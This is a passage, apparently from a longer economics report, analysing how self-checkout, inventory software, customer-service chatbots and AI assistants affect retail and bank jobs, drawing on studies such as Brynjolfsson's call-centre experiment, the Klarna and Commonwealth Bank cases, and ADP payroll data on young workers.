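| Correcting errors | The attendant, more often than before |
| Answering questions and handling returns | Staff, often at another till |
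| Watching for theft | Scales, cameras and the attendant |
| Supervising several machines | The attendant (a new task) |

Payment is the only task in the table that the machine largely takes over. Customers now scan the items themselves, which employees used to do. In *Pseudo-Automation*, Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025) use the title term for machines that move work from employees to unpaid customers. Shops had shifted work this way before. Grocery clerks used to fetch and measure out goods from a customer's list, until the Piggly Wiggly chain let customers collect goods from the aisles themselves in 1916. A few newer checkouts, such as those at the clothing chain Uniqlo, automate the scanning by reading radio tags on the goods.

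Both kinds of machine displace cashiers, but they differ in how much the economy gains. When a customer takes three minutes to do what a cashier did in two, the shop saves money but the work takes longer. Moradi and colleagues therefore class self-checkout among Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so" technologies, which do little to raise productivity.

Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 US states about the work that remained alongside self-checkout. Attendants at the machines had to help several customers at once, and their conversations almost always began with a problem. They also had to stop people stealing, which made some customers hostile. To avoid arguments, they blamed the machine or offered extra help so they could check a basket. Work at the staffed tills became harder because customers with only a few items used the machines, leaving cashiers with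 the full trolleys, so some cashiers preferred to supervise the machines.

The first ten interviewees came from a workers' rights group and an online forum for retail staff, where complaints are common, so the researchers recruited the other 12 through a Facebook advertisement. Both sets of interviewees gave similar answers. Twenty of the 22 were still working as cashiers, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who lost their jobs.

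In Autor and Thompson's study, occupations that lost their simple tasks tended to become better paid, because fewer people could do the remaining work. Self-checkout attendants are unlikely to see the same effect. They have more problems to solve than cashiers at staffed tills, but a supermarket manager told Andrews, in *The End of the (Checkout) Line?*, that he could train someone for the job in about an hour.

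### Petrol stations as a measured case

American petrol stations made the same change decades earlier, and the results are easier to measure because a gallon of petrol is the same whoever holds the nozzle. The share of stations with self-service pumps rose from 8 percent in 1972 to 80 percent in 1997. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, used census records of each station's staff, pumps and gallons sold for 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992. Their model comes down to this:

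Attendants needed = α × gallons sold per year / 278,460

If cars arrive without a break and each 10.5-gallon fill-up takes four minutes, a pump dispenses 278,460 gallons in the hours one attendant works in a year, at 34 hours a week. In the researchers' preferred estimate, the number of attendants needed per car at the pump, α, is about 1.58 for full service and 1.22 for self-service. A station that sells 700,000 gallons a year therefore needs about four attendants for full service and about three for self-service.

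The researchers' preferred estimate is a fall of about a quarter, but their other estimates range from 17 to 52 percent. The preferred estimate follows the same stations over time and allows for their shops and repair bays. Owners chose when to switch, so it is still not an experiment. Most of the data come from before drivers could pay at the pump, when a self-service station still needed someone to take the money.

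The official productivity figures were misleading about this change. In the example, sales per attendant rise by a third, from 175,000 gallons to 233,000, but part of the increase comes from work that drivers now do themselves. Drivers got a lower price in return, since full-service petrol cost about 7 percent more than self-service in 1982, a bigger difference than the wages saved can explain. But supermarket customers who scan their own goods generally pay the same prices as everyone else.

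### Cashier employment

There is little causal evidence on shop cashiers. Kim, Kwon and colleagues, in *From Human Cashiers to Machine*, used difference-in-differences to study a Korean chain of office-supply shops. Three of its stores installed self-checkouts between January 2022 and February 2023, and 17 did not. They had daily records for each store from January 2021 to May 2023.

| At the staffed tills | Change relative to stores without self-checkout |
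|---|---|
| Transactions | −15.9% |
| Value of the average basket | +7.4% |
| Cashiers working on a given day | −4.1% |
| Transactions per cashier | −9.9% |

An average store had 2.6 cashiers on a given day, so a 4.1 percent fall means one fewer cashier about every nine days. The actual loss of work may be smaller, because the study counts only people who rang up sales. A cashier who spent the day supervising the new machines would not be counted, despite still working.

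The estimate also rests on only three stores, no matter how many days of data each one supplies. When Kim and colleagues compared each adopting store with only its closest match, the number of cashiers did not change. They report the fall in cashiers in their results but describe staffing as stable in their conclusions. Stable staffing is the safer reading, and it applies to one chain over a few months.

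Andrews interviewed 15 managers at seven stores of a unionised supermarket chain in the north-eastern United States, along with the president of the local union. Managers generally said that self-checkout had not reduced staffing, and several could not fill the jobs they had. The union contract barred the chain from dismissing anyone because of the machines. But one manager, Barry, said that when cashiers left, he might not replace them, "Because now we got four self-checkouts." One of Moradi's interviewees ran a small shop on a military base. After an employee there retired, the general manager installed a self-checkout and joked that it was the replacement.

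As at Cabot Bank, jobs that disappear this way do not show up as layoffs. Andrews also points out that national supermarket employment stayed roughly flat as the machines spread, but that does not show how many people the shops would have hired without the machines.

Official job counts also don't isolate the effect of self-checkout. According to FRED, the number of full-time cashiers rose from 1.35 million in 2000 to 1.46 million in 2007, while self-checkouts were spreading, but that series leaves out the many cashiers who work part-time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers* gives 3,106,300 jobs of all kinds in 2025 and projects a fall of 6 percent, or 200,600, by 2035. It attributes the decline to self-checkout and online shopping without separating their effects.

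The projected loss is about 20,000 jobs a year, while the bureau expects 521,300 openings a year as cashiers retire or change occupation. Shops could therefore make the whole reduction by leaving about one opening in 26 unfilled. Current cashiers would keep their jobs, but there would be fewer openings for people looking for a first job.

### Errors, theft and queues

Customers at self-checkouts make more mistakes than trained cashiers and have more chances to steal. A June 2026 study by Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, drew on data from 39 retailers. Where self-checkout was available, it handled 54 percent of transactions. Store losses rose by an average of 22 percent in the first year after installation.

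In the university's summary, the 22 percent covers losses of every kind, but The Grocer, a trade magazine, describes it all as theft. Retailers cannot reliably distinguish theft from other losses, and their estimates of the deliberate share range from 6 to 80 percent.

| Type of loss | Frequency | Average cost each | Cost per 100 transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed scan | 1 to 4.8% of transactions | €2.50 | €2.50 to €12 |
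| Wrong item chosen on screen | 0.18 to 0.2% | €1.50 | About €0.30 |
| Walkaway (customer leaves without paying) | Much rarer than missed scans | €88 | €6 to €14 |

The cost of walkaways in the last column is a rough estimate. It assumes an average basket of €20 and uses the range of 0.3 to 0.7 percent of self-checkout sales that retailers typically gave in *Managing walkaways at the self checkout*. That report is by ECR Retail Loss, a research group that works with retailers and also commissioned the Leicester study. On these figures, a handful of unpaid trolleys can cost as much as hundreds of missed scans. Some walkaways happen by accident, when a contactless payment fails and the customer doesn't notice.

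Together, the figures in the table imply losses of about 0.4 to 1.3 percent of self-checkout sales. Retail Customer Experience published a much higher figure of 3.5 percent, against 0.21 percent at staffed tills. That figure comes from Grabango's analysis of nearly 5,000 transactions and deserves less weight because the company sold competing checkout-free systems.

The speed of a self-checkout queue depends on the attendant as well as the machines. Suppose a customer takes three minutes at a machine and a cashier would take two. Four machines with one attendant can serve 80 customers an hour, while one cashier serves 30, so the queue moves faster even though each customer takes longer. If one customer in ten needs a minute of help, the attendant is busy for eight minutes of that hour. A 2006 study that Andrews cites found that one in three needed help. If each of them needed two minutes,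 the attendant would be busy for 53 minutes, and customers would often have to wait for help.

Some retailers have cut back on self-checkout. The discount chain Dollar General removed it from 12,000 stores in 2024, and Target limited it to ten items at about the same time, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026). Booths, a British supermarket chain, removed the machines from all but two of its stores after shoppers complained. In a 2026 survey of 340 retailers by Toast, which sells till systems, 36 percent planned to invest in self-checkout, down from 43 percent a year earlier. Madison (2025), in *Shrink Broke Self-Checkout*, argues that the technology worked but shops installed it on a scale that assumed perfect behaviour and supervision.

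Other retailers have kept the machines and reduced their losses. When a screen prompts customers to check or rescan an item, they correct the mistake more than 80 percent of the time. One retailer had 28 percent fewer walkaways after it installed exit gates. Convenience Store, another trade magazine, reports that total losses in the Leicester study are no higher now than in 2018.

### Wages saved against stock lost

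Whether self-checkout pays for itself depends on a few numbers that vary by store. Suppose a supermarket sells $400,000 of goods a week in 16,000 transactions and moves 54 percent of them, or 8,640, to eight self-checkout machines. These would mostly be small baskets, since Neerman (2026), in *Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage*, reports that self-checkout handles 54 percent of transactions but only 41 percent of sales.

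Each of these baskets used to take a cashier two minutes. The store is open 100 hours a week and has one attendant for every four machines, the ratio that one of Andrews's managers described. An hour of work costs $20, which is above the $16.45 median wage for cashiers in food shops to allow for payroll taxes. Losses rise by 0.26 percent of total sales, the first-year average in Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics* (2026). Everseen sells software that detects missed scans, but it takes this figure from the Leicester study. The other numbers are invented.

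| Item | Calculation | Dollars a week |
|---|---|---|
| Cashier hours saved | 288 hours × $20 | +5,760 |
| Attendants | 200 hours × $20 | −4,000 |
| Extra stock loss | 0.26% of $400,000 | −1,040 |
| Buying and maintaining machines | 8 × $60 | −480 |
| Net gain | | +240 |

The gain is so small that one change can reverse it. If a third attendant works 40 busy hours a week, the store loses $560. British stores with self-checkout lose 0.61 percentage points more of their sales than those without it, and at that rate this store would lose $1,160 a week. This comparison probably overstates the effect, since stores with self-checkout may differ in other ways, such as being in busier places. The retailer with exit gates cut its losses by 0.3 to 0.4 percent of sales, which would save this store at least $1,200 a week before the cost of the gates.

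The example also shows why employment may fall much less than the number of customers at the tills. If the other 7,360 baskets take three and a half minutes each, the store's paid checkout hours fall from 717 to 629 a week, or 12 percent, even though more than half of the transactions have moved to machines.

### Ordering, shelf checks and prices

Behind the tills, software increasingly decides how much stock to order. It forecasts sales from past data and then balances the cost of running out against the cost of having too much. For goods that spoil, the standard rule is to order enough to meet demand on this share of days:

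Share of days = profit on a sale / (profit on a sale + loss on an unsold item)

A sandwich that costs $2 and sells for $5 earns $3 if someone buys it and loses $2 if the shop throws it away, so the shop should order enough to meet demand on 60 percent of days. If demand is equally likely to be any number from 21 to 30, that means ordering 26. Software can repeat this routine calculation for thousands of products every night. A manager who knows that a football match will bring crowds tomorrow may still choose a better quantity.

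Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested this kind of discretion in a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average. They helped with products whose sales were still growing but hurt with mature and declining ones, probably because past sales predict demand much better for old products than for new ones. The suppliers in Costello and colleagues' lending experiment also gained from discretion only where the model had little information. A retailer could therefore let people decide on new products and leave the rest to software, but that would need fewer hours of skilled work than having people review every order.

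Automated ordering also depends on accurate stock records, and self-checkout makes those records less accurate. Suppose the software reorders a sauce when its records show two jars left, and customers leave with three jars they haven't scanned. When the shelf is empty, the records still show three. With no jars left to sell, that number never falls to two, so the software never reorders. Santiago Gallino, a professor at the Wharton business school, describes this loss of information in an article by Knowledge at Wharton. Someone has to walk the aisles and correct the records, so self-checkout can add work for store staff.

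Electronic shelf labels remove the task of changing paper price labels without passing it to customers. If a shop changes 1,000 paper labels a week at half a minute each, electronic ones save just over eight hours a week. They also let software change prices as often as the retailer likes, for example to sell food that is about to expire. In Toast's survey, at least 40 percent of retailers planned to invest in electronic labels.

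### Robots and shops without tills

Robots have spread much further in retailers' warehouses than in shops. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of them carry shelves to workers, who no longer have to walk to the goods but still do much of the picking by hand.

Shelf-scanning robots have been less successful in shops. Walmart ended its contract with one supplier, Bossa Nova, in 2020. The Wall Street Journal reported that Walmart had found simpler methods that worked about as well, and that more of its staff were already walking the aisles to collect online orders. Workers who can check shelves while doing other tasks reduce the need for a robot that only checks shelves.

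Amazon also tried to remove the checkout. Its Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to record what customers take and charges them as they leave. The Information, a technology news site, reported that about 1,000 people in India had to review roughly 70 percent of transactions in 2022. Amazon denied that people were watching shoppers from afar and said the workers were labelling data to train the system. It dropped the system from its grocery stores in 2024.

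Despite automation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) projects that the number of retail salespeople, who advise customers and sell goods, will fall by only 0.3 percent by 2035, from 3,998,100 to 3,984,100.

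## Customer service and online selling

People who bank by phone or shop online ask their questions through a call centre or chat window rather than at a counter. Banks and retailers both employ many customer service agents to answer these questions, and the agents' tasks are similar in the two industries. An agent looks up the customer's record, works out what has gone wrong and explains what the company can do about it.

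### The steps of a contact

Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, received about 400,000 requests a day in early 2024 for chat support after a purchase. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Taobao handles these requests.

| Step | What happens at Taobao |
|---|---|
| Sorting | A chatbot retrieves the customer's order history |
| A machine's answer | The chatbot suggests a solution from a fixed list |
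| Transfer to a person | If that fails, the customer can move to an agent in the same window |
| Resolution | The agent identifies the problem, proposes a solution and sometimes has to contact the seller |
| Follow-up | The customer can rate the chat, and Alibaba checks whether they return with the same problem within three days |

The agents in the study, all in their first year, spent just under eight minutes on an average chat and had almost three chats open at once. After 38 percent of chats, the customer came back about the same problem within three days, so even human agents often don't resolve a problem in one chat.

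### Contacts that end without a person

Companies that use chatbots often publish the share of contacts resolved without a person, which the industry also calls the automated resolution rate or containment rate:

Automated rate = contacts that end without a transfer to a person / all contacts

Definitions vary, but many companies treat a contact as resolved if the customer leaves without reaching an agent. That count includes customers who gave up and those who closed the chat and phoned instead.

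Suppose 1,000 customers a day contact a bank, and agents spend an average of eight minutes on each. The simple questions, which make up 60 percent, take five minutes, and the rest take twelve and a half. The bank then installs a chatbot that handles all the simple questions without a transfer, but a quarter of those customers later call an agent. Each of these calls takes seven minutes, because the customer has to explain what the chatbot got wrong.

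| | Calculation | Minutes of agents' time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 1,000 × 8 | 8,000 |
| What a 60 percent saving would leave | 400 × 8 | 3,200 |
| Harder cases that still go to agents | 400 × 12.5 | 5,000 |
| Customers who come back | 150 × 7 | 1,050 |
| Actual total after the chatbot | | 6,050 |

The bank can truthfully report that its chatbot handles 60 percent of first contacts, but it saves only 24 percent of its agents' time. In general:

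Share of time saved = 1 − [(1 − a) × H + a × r × B] / T

Here a is the automated rate, r is the share of those customers who come back, H is the time a harder case takes, B is the time a returning customer takes, and T is the old average.

A stricter measure would count a problem as solved only if the customer did not return within a few days. That gives 45 percent in the example, which still overstates the saving because the chatbot handled the quickest questions. The example also leaves out people who come back after talking to an agent. To find out whether its chatbot causes extra calls, a company has to compare how often customers return after using it with how often they return after asking an agent similar questions.

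### Assistants that advise an agent

Some companies give the software to the agent instead of the customer. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) is the best-known study of this. It followed 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who gave technical support by chat to small US businesses for a large American software company. Chats lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time finding out what was wrong.

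The tool used a version of GPT, the family of OpenAI models that later powered ChatGPT. The tool's maker trained it further on the company's own chats, labeled by whether the agent solved the problem, how long it took and whether the agent was a top performer. The tool suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the agents could see the suggestions, and on average they followed 38 percent of them.

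The company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Because its budget was limited and only two people ran the training sessions, members of the same team got access at different times. In all, 1,636 agents got access. The economists used difference-in-differences to compare them with colleagues who did not yet have the tool.

| Measure | Average before | Change with the tool |
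|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30, or 15 percent |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes, or 8.5 percent |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37, or about 15 percent |
| Share of chats that solved the problem | 82 percent | +1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Customers who would recommend the agent, minus those who would not | 80 points | No meaningful change |

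Chats per hour rose by more than shorter chats alone would explain, because agents also handled more of them at once.

Beginners gained far more than experienced staff. Less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30 percent more problems an hour, and the least skilled fifth solved 36 percent more. Agents with more than a year in the job solved no more than before. The best agents solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems, perhaps because they accepted quick suggestions where they would once have written something better. New agents who had the tool from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. Older articles give gains of 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices, figures taken from the first draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

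The size of the gain, 15 percent, is less certain than its existence. Managers chose which agents got the tool, and those agents were already solving more problems than the others. The estimate was 24 percent before the economists compared each agent with their own earlier record. It was about 28 percent when they used the date an agent's whole team began to receive the tool, which managers could less easily tie to one person's performance. A small pilot, in which the company picked 22 agents at random, gave results similar to the main estimate.

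Agents at this company seem to have learned something from the software's suggestions. When the software broke down, they still did better than they had before they first used it, and those who had used it longest gained most. Beginners were therefore probably not just copying better answers. In laboratory experiments, however, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that such copying, which they call "passive pasting", may explain some of the gains.

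If agents solve 15 percent more problems an hour, a company needs 13 percent fewer hours to solve the same number. Customers rarely pay for customer service, so lowering its cost does little to raise the number of questions they ask. A company could still use the saved time to shorten queues. If it preferred to cut staff, it could make the whole reduction in about three months without layoffs, because about 60 percent of call centre agents leave each year by industry estimates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on hiring or pay, but they found that fewer of the newer agents left, which would slow such a reduction.

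### A newer assistant with smaller savings

The Taobao experiment tested a more recent tool, an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen language models. Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 agents access to it for four weeks in January and February 2024. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, and agents could send the text with one click, edit it or ignore it. On an average day, agents with access used its suggestions in 29 percent of their chats.

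Agents with access to the tool identified problems 7.9 percent faster, but their chats were only 1.1 percent shorter, a saving of about five seconds. Identifying the problem takes about 36 seconds of an eight-minute chat, so even a tool that did it instantly would shorten the chat by only 8 percent. At the American software company, this step took up much more of the conversation, so a tool could save more time. A bank could start to estimate which result to expect by timing the steps of its own chats.

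Customers were slightly happier. The share of rated chats that received one or two stars out of five fell 1.2 percentage points from 35 percent. But customers came back with the same problem as often as before. Ni and colleagues suggest this is because Alibaba's rules on what agents may offer did not change. The assistant can help agents explain more quickly and politely that they can't approve a refund, but the customer still doesn't get the money.

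The weakest agents gained most here, too. Ni and colleagues sorted agents into fifths by earlier customer ratings. With the tool, average ratings rose by 0.81 points for the lowest fifth and fell by 0.28 for the highest. The highest-rated agents spent more time in other chats and took longer to reply, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes.

These differences are probably too large. An agent received only about 33 ratings in four weeks, so some agents were in the bottom fifth through bad luck, and their ratings would have risen without any tool. Comparing them with equally low-rated agents in the control group would remove this problem, but the method as described seems to compare each fifth with the whole control group. If the insignificant effect for the fourth group counts as zero, the five effects average about 0.16 points, nearly four times the 0.04 that the researchers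 found for all agents. The average effects don't have this weakness. The fall in quality among the best agents is more believable than the size of that fall, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a small decline.

### Generative AI along the path to a sale

Retailers can also use language models before a customer buys anything. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments run on a large international shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two others consulted for it.

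| Step of selling | What customers or sellers had without generative AI | Effect of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before a purchase | A message that no service was available | Sales +16.3% |
| Search | Basic translation of the search words | Sales +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Descriptions by people, or none | Sales +2.1% |
| Marketing messages to phones | About 2,000 messages written by people | Sales +1.6%, not significant |
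| Titles of Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | Sales −4.5%, not significant |
| Disputes over card payments | A few outsourced workers, who mostly used templates | 15% higher success rate |
| Live chat with customers who don't speak English | Agents in the Philippines who wrote in English | Customer satisfaction +5.2% |

The last two results come from the platform's own analysts, who did not report statistical significance. In the other experiments, sales rose because more people bought something, while the average purchase stayed about the same size. Customers did not return more goods or leave worse ratings, so there is no sign that the software led them to buy things they regretted.

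The gains depended on what the AI replaced. Better descriptions raised sales by 6.5 percent for English-language products whose existing descriptions had fewer than 50 words, but the effect was not significant for products with longer ones. The advertisement titles may have failed because the model removed phrases that attract shoppers, such as "New Arrival". Marketing messages persuaded more people to buy, but purchases were so rare that the change in total sales could have been due to chance.

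The 16.3 percent for the chatbot is large partly because the alternative was no help at all. Fang and colleagues also tested it against human agents, and against a service that began with the chatbot and transferred customers to a person when it failed. Their estimates imply these averages:

| Service before a purchase | Sales per customer | Share of customers who bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.69 | 6.0% |
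| Agents only | $1.89 | 7.4% |
| Chatbot only | $1.96 | 7.3% |
| Chatbot, then an agent if needed | $2.11 | 7.8% |

The chatbot sold about as much as people did, though the true difference could be anything from 6 percent less to 14 percent more. Adding human agents to the chatbot brought in another $0.15 per customer, which is probably too little to distinguish from chance and might not cover the cost of the agents. If one customer in five asked for a person and each of those chats cost $1, the agents would cost $0.20 per customer, more than the extra sales.

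Most of the gain from the chatbot came from work that nobody had been doing, because the platform kept its few agents for problems after a purchase. Fang and colleagues did not measure whether the platform changed its staffing, but using the chatbot for this work displaced nobody, although it removed a reason to hire. In the payment disputes, by contrast, AI took over cases that three to five outsourced workers had handled. Live translation could also eliminate jobs. Agents who are native speakers of the customer's language cost about three times as much as agents in the Philippines, and the translation tool makes it easier to do without the native speakers.

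The researchers estimate that the four uses that raised sales are worth about $5 a year per consumer. That is probably too high for an average shopper, because at most a third of it comes from the chatbot and applies only to people who ask questions before buying. The estimate also covers extra revenue rather than profit and leaves out the cost of the AI.

### Advising or answering alone

| | Assistant that advises an agent | System that answers alone |
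|---|---|---|
| Who answers the customer | An agent, who can ignore the suggestion | The machine, until the customer reaches a person |
| Effect on agents' work | Augmentation | Displacement, unless nobody did the work before |
| What limits the time saved | Agents still read, decide and follow company rules | Customers come back, and harder cases remain |
| Measured results | 15 percent more problems solved per hour (Brynjolfsson and colleagues); chats 1.1 percent shorter (Ni and colleagues) | Sales about equal to those of human agents (Fang and colleagues) |
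| Likely effect on beginners | They improve fastest | They lose the simple questions they would learn on |

The American company's tool learned from the chats of its best agents, and the same records could train software that answers customers without an agent. As far as the economists report, those agents received no extra pay for their contribution. They also have less reason to write original answers once the tool suggests one, which could leave later versions with less to learn from. The number of young customer service workers in the United States has fallen since ChatGPT's release, according to *What is really happening to jobs*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). The next section covers how much of this decline is due to AI.

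All three sets of experiments ended by mid-2024, and the largest gain for agents came from a 2020 tool. Models in late 2026 are far more capable, and many can take actions as well as write. A system allowed to issue refunds could solve some of the problems that the Taobao assistant could only describe, so the result for repeat contacts may not hold for newer systems.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is a well-known example of a company that replaced agents with AI and then changed course. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology was handling two thirds of its customer service chats. Fortune (2024) reported that the average conversation had shortened from 11 minutes to two, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent and that Klarna expected a $40 million gain in profit that year. Klarna said the assistant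 did the work of 700 full-time agents.

Klarna's assistant handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, according to Customer Experience Dive. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents could spend about three minutes on each of those chats, far less than the 11 minutes a chat used to take. Agents who handle several chats at once spend less time on each than the customer does, and the assistant probably took the shorter questions. The fall from 11 minutes to two therefore mostly saves customers time. Klarna's figure of 700 agents better measures the labour saved, but it depends on how the company counted chats that later reached a person.

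Meanwhile, Klarna had stopped hiring. Finextra reports that its workforce shrank from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because it did not replace people who left, and that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski wanted to reduce it to 2,000. Klarna was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Fortune (2024) noted that December, so it had a reason to advertise savings from AI.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had paid too much attention to cost and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Klarna began a trial of what he called "an Uber-type of setup", in which people log in and answer customers from home. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that he hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna employed through outside companies. A spokesperson told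 Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance service agents.

Klarna kept the assistant after what many headlines called a reversal, and the assistant still handled two thirds of inquiries. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that it did the work of more than 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). Morningstar's *Klarna Group PLC* now lists 2,831 employees, fewer than before the change. Klarna's admission is good evidence that a company can automate more of its service than it later thinks wise, since Klarna had a strong incentive to say the opposite. But it published no measure of how far quality had fallen, and it did not refill the jobs it had left empty.

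Klarna's employee count is also a poor guide to lost service jobs, because it probably leaves out outsourced agents. If the assistant displaced several hundred people, most of them may have worked for other companies. In November 2026, Klarna announced another assistant, which finds products, buys them and handles returns (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). Klarna has only opened a waiting list for it, so there are no results yet.

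### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, cancelled 45 customer service job cuts that it had announced in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot, software that answers phone calls. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank workers, took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

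In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It said it had not considered everything relevant to the business when it decided it no longer needed the jobs. The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move to another role or leave.

The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week did not support cutting 45 jobs. Even if each call had taken an agent 20 minutes, that comes to about 670 hours, or the weekly work of 18 people on a 38-hour week. The bot could have removed 2,000 calls a week, as the bank said, while total calls still rose, as the union said, if other calls grew by more than that. The case is therefore better evidence of poor planning than of a bad bot. It also involved only a small share of the bank's tens of thousands of staff, and those workers had a union to contest the numbers, which many call centre workers don't have.

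## Payroll records and announced job cuts

Deciding whether the voice bot had eliminated 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank required an estimate of how many agents the bank would have needed without it. Economists who study AI and employment face the same problem on a larger scale. They can compare occupations, age groups and countries, whereas a reader of a company's announcement can usually look only at that company and its explanation.

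### Young workers in the ADP records

ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, handles pay for firms with more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow full-time employment from January 2021 to June 2026. They kept only firms with records for every month, which left between 3.5 and 5 million workers. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by β, the exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues, and measured how employment in each group changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

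They found no sign of economy-wide displacement. By June 2026, employment at these firms had risen by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent from 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 jobs these workers held in the exposed occupations in 2022, there were later 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as it did in the other groups. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. For the younger workers, the same measure gave a shortfall of 15 percent in the July 2025 data.

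A 19 percent gap can exist without widespread job losses because it affects few people. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the sample in November 2022. About 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, or about 42 of every 1,000 workers of all ages. By June 2026 those 42 jobs had fallen to about 38. They would have grown to about 46 at the pace of the less exposed occupations. The shortfall is about nine jobs per 1,000, or just under 1 percent of employment.

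Firms created this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Departures also fell, and among young workers they fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in jobs with little exposure. Most of the people affected were therefore never hired, as in the bank and shop departments that shrank by not replacing people who left. Base pay changed little with exposure, but the records leave out bonuses and commissions, which are important in sales and finance.

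The decline continued in mid-2026. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update from ADP's research arm, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3 percent lower in June than a year earlier, the 33rd consecutive year-on-year fall. For workers aged 26 to 30, the fall was 2.6 percent.

The size of these results depends partly on the sample. It contains too many large firms and too few shops and restaurants, and its total employment grew about twice as fast as that of the whole country. Job titles were missing for roughly 30 percent of the records, and the researchers filled in many of them from the same worker's earlier or later titles. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 12 percent when the filled-in titles were included and by 8 percent when they were not.

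### Customer service, bank and shop jobs

Customer service representatives are among the most exposed fifth of occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the results every month, showed in October 2026 that since ChatGPT's release, their employment had fallen noticeably at ages 22 to 25 and 26 to 30 and grown in every older group. The ADP study shows this result as a chart in its online appendix, without a percentage. The 19 percent is an average for all highly exposed occupations, so it does not measure the loss of call centre jobs.

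This result can be true alongside that of the experiment with support agents that Brynjolfsson ran with other colleagues, in which beginners gained most from an AI assistant. If a tool lets beginners solve 30 percent more problems an hour, a company with a fixed number of problems needs 23 percent fewer of their hours. Chatbots also take the simple questions that companies used to give to new staff. The payroll records cannot show which of these happened, if either did.

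Tellers, loan officers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists are in the most exposed fifth as well. Retail salespeople are in the middle group, and cashiers and stock clerks are in the second-least exposed group. Employment of stock clerks shows little relationship with age, as one would expect if the gap among young workers were related to AI. The study provides weak evidence about cashiers because it covers few shops and its main results leave out part-time staff.

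### Where people use AI to automate and where it assists them

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether it matters how people use AI. They used data from Anthropic, which had its Claude model sort conversations with Claude into two kinds. In automating use, a person hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document. In assisting use, the person works on the task with Claude, asks it to explain something, or has it check finished work.

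The researchers then estimated how employment changed in occupations with more of each kind of use, holding the other kind and total use constant. The table shows the change associated with a moderate increase (one standard deviation) in each.

| Age | More automating use | More assisting use |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | −9.8 points | +1.6 points, not significant |
| 26 to 30 | −3.6 points | +1.0 point, not significant |
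| 41 to 49 | −0.8 points, not significant | +2.4 points |
| 50 and over | −0.6 points, not significant | +1.5 points, weakly significant |

More recent data on Claude use showed a similar pattern, with customer service representatives among the jobs with the most automating use. In the older data, tellers were among the jobs with the least assisting use, though people rarely use Claude for the work of such occupations.

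This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates or worse schooling would not obviously hurt young workers most in the occupations where people delegate whole tasks to a chatbot. But the labels describe what one person did in one conversation. When an accountant hands Claude a whole spreadsheet, that counts as automating use, even though the accountant still has a job. Tasks that are easy to give to a machine may also be easy to move to a cheaper office abroad, and the fall in employment would look the same in American payroll records.

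### Rival explanations and the replies to them

Other things changed in the same years, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their estimate, adjusting for several of those changes. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjustment | Gap without it | Gap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.9 points | 17.8 points |
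| Remote work | 17.9 | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 17.9 | 9.1 |
| All three | 17.9 | 8.0, not significant |
| Leaving out computer occupations | 19.3 | 19.0 |
| Leaving out technology firms | 19.3 | 16.6 |

The last two rows start from a higher figure because they use a larger set of firms.

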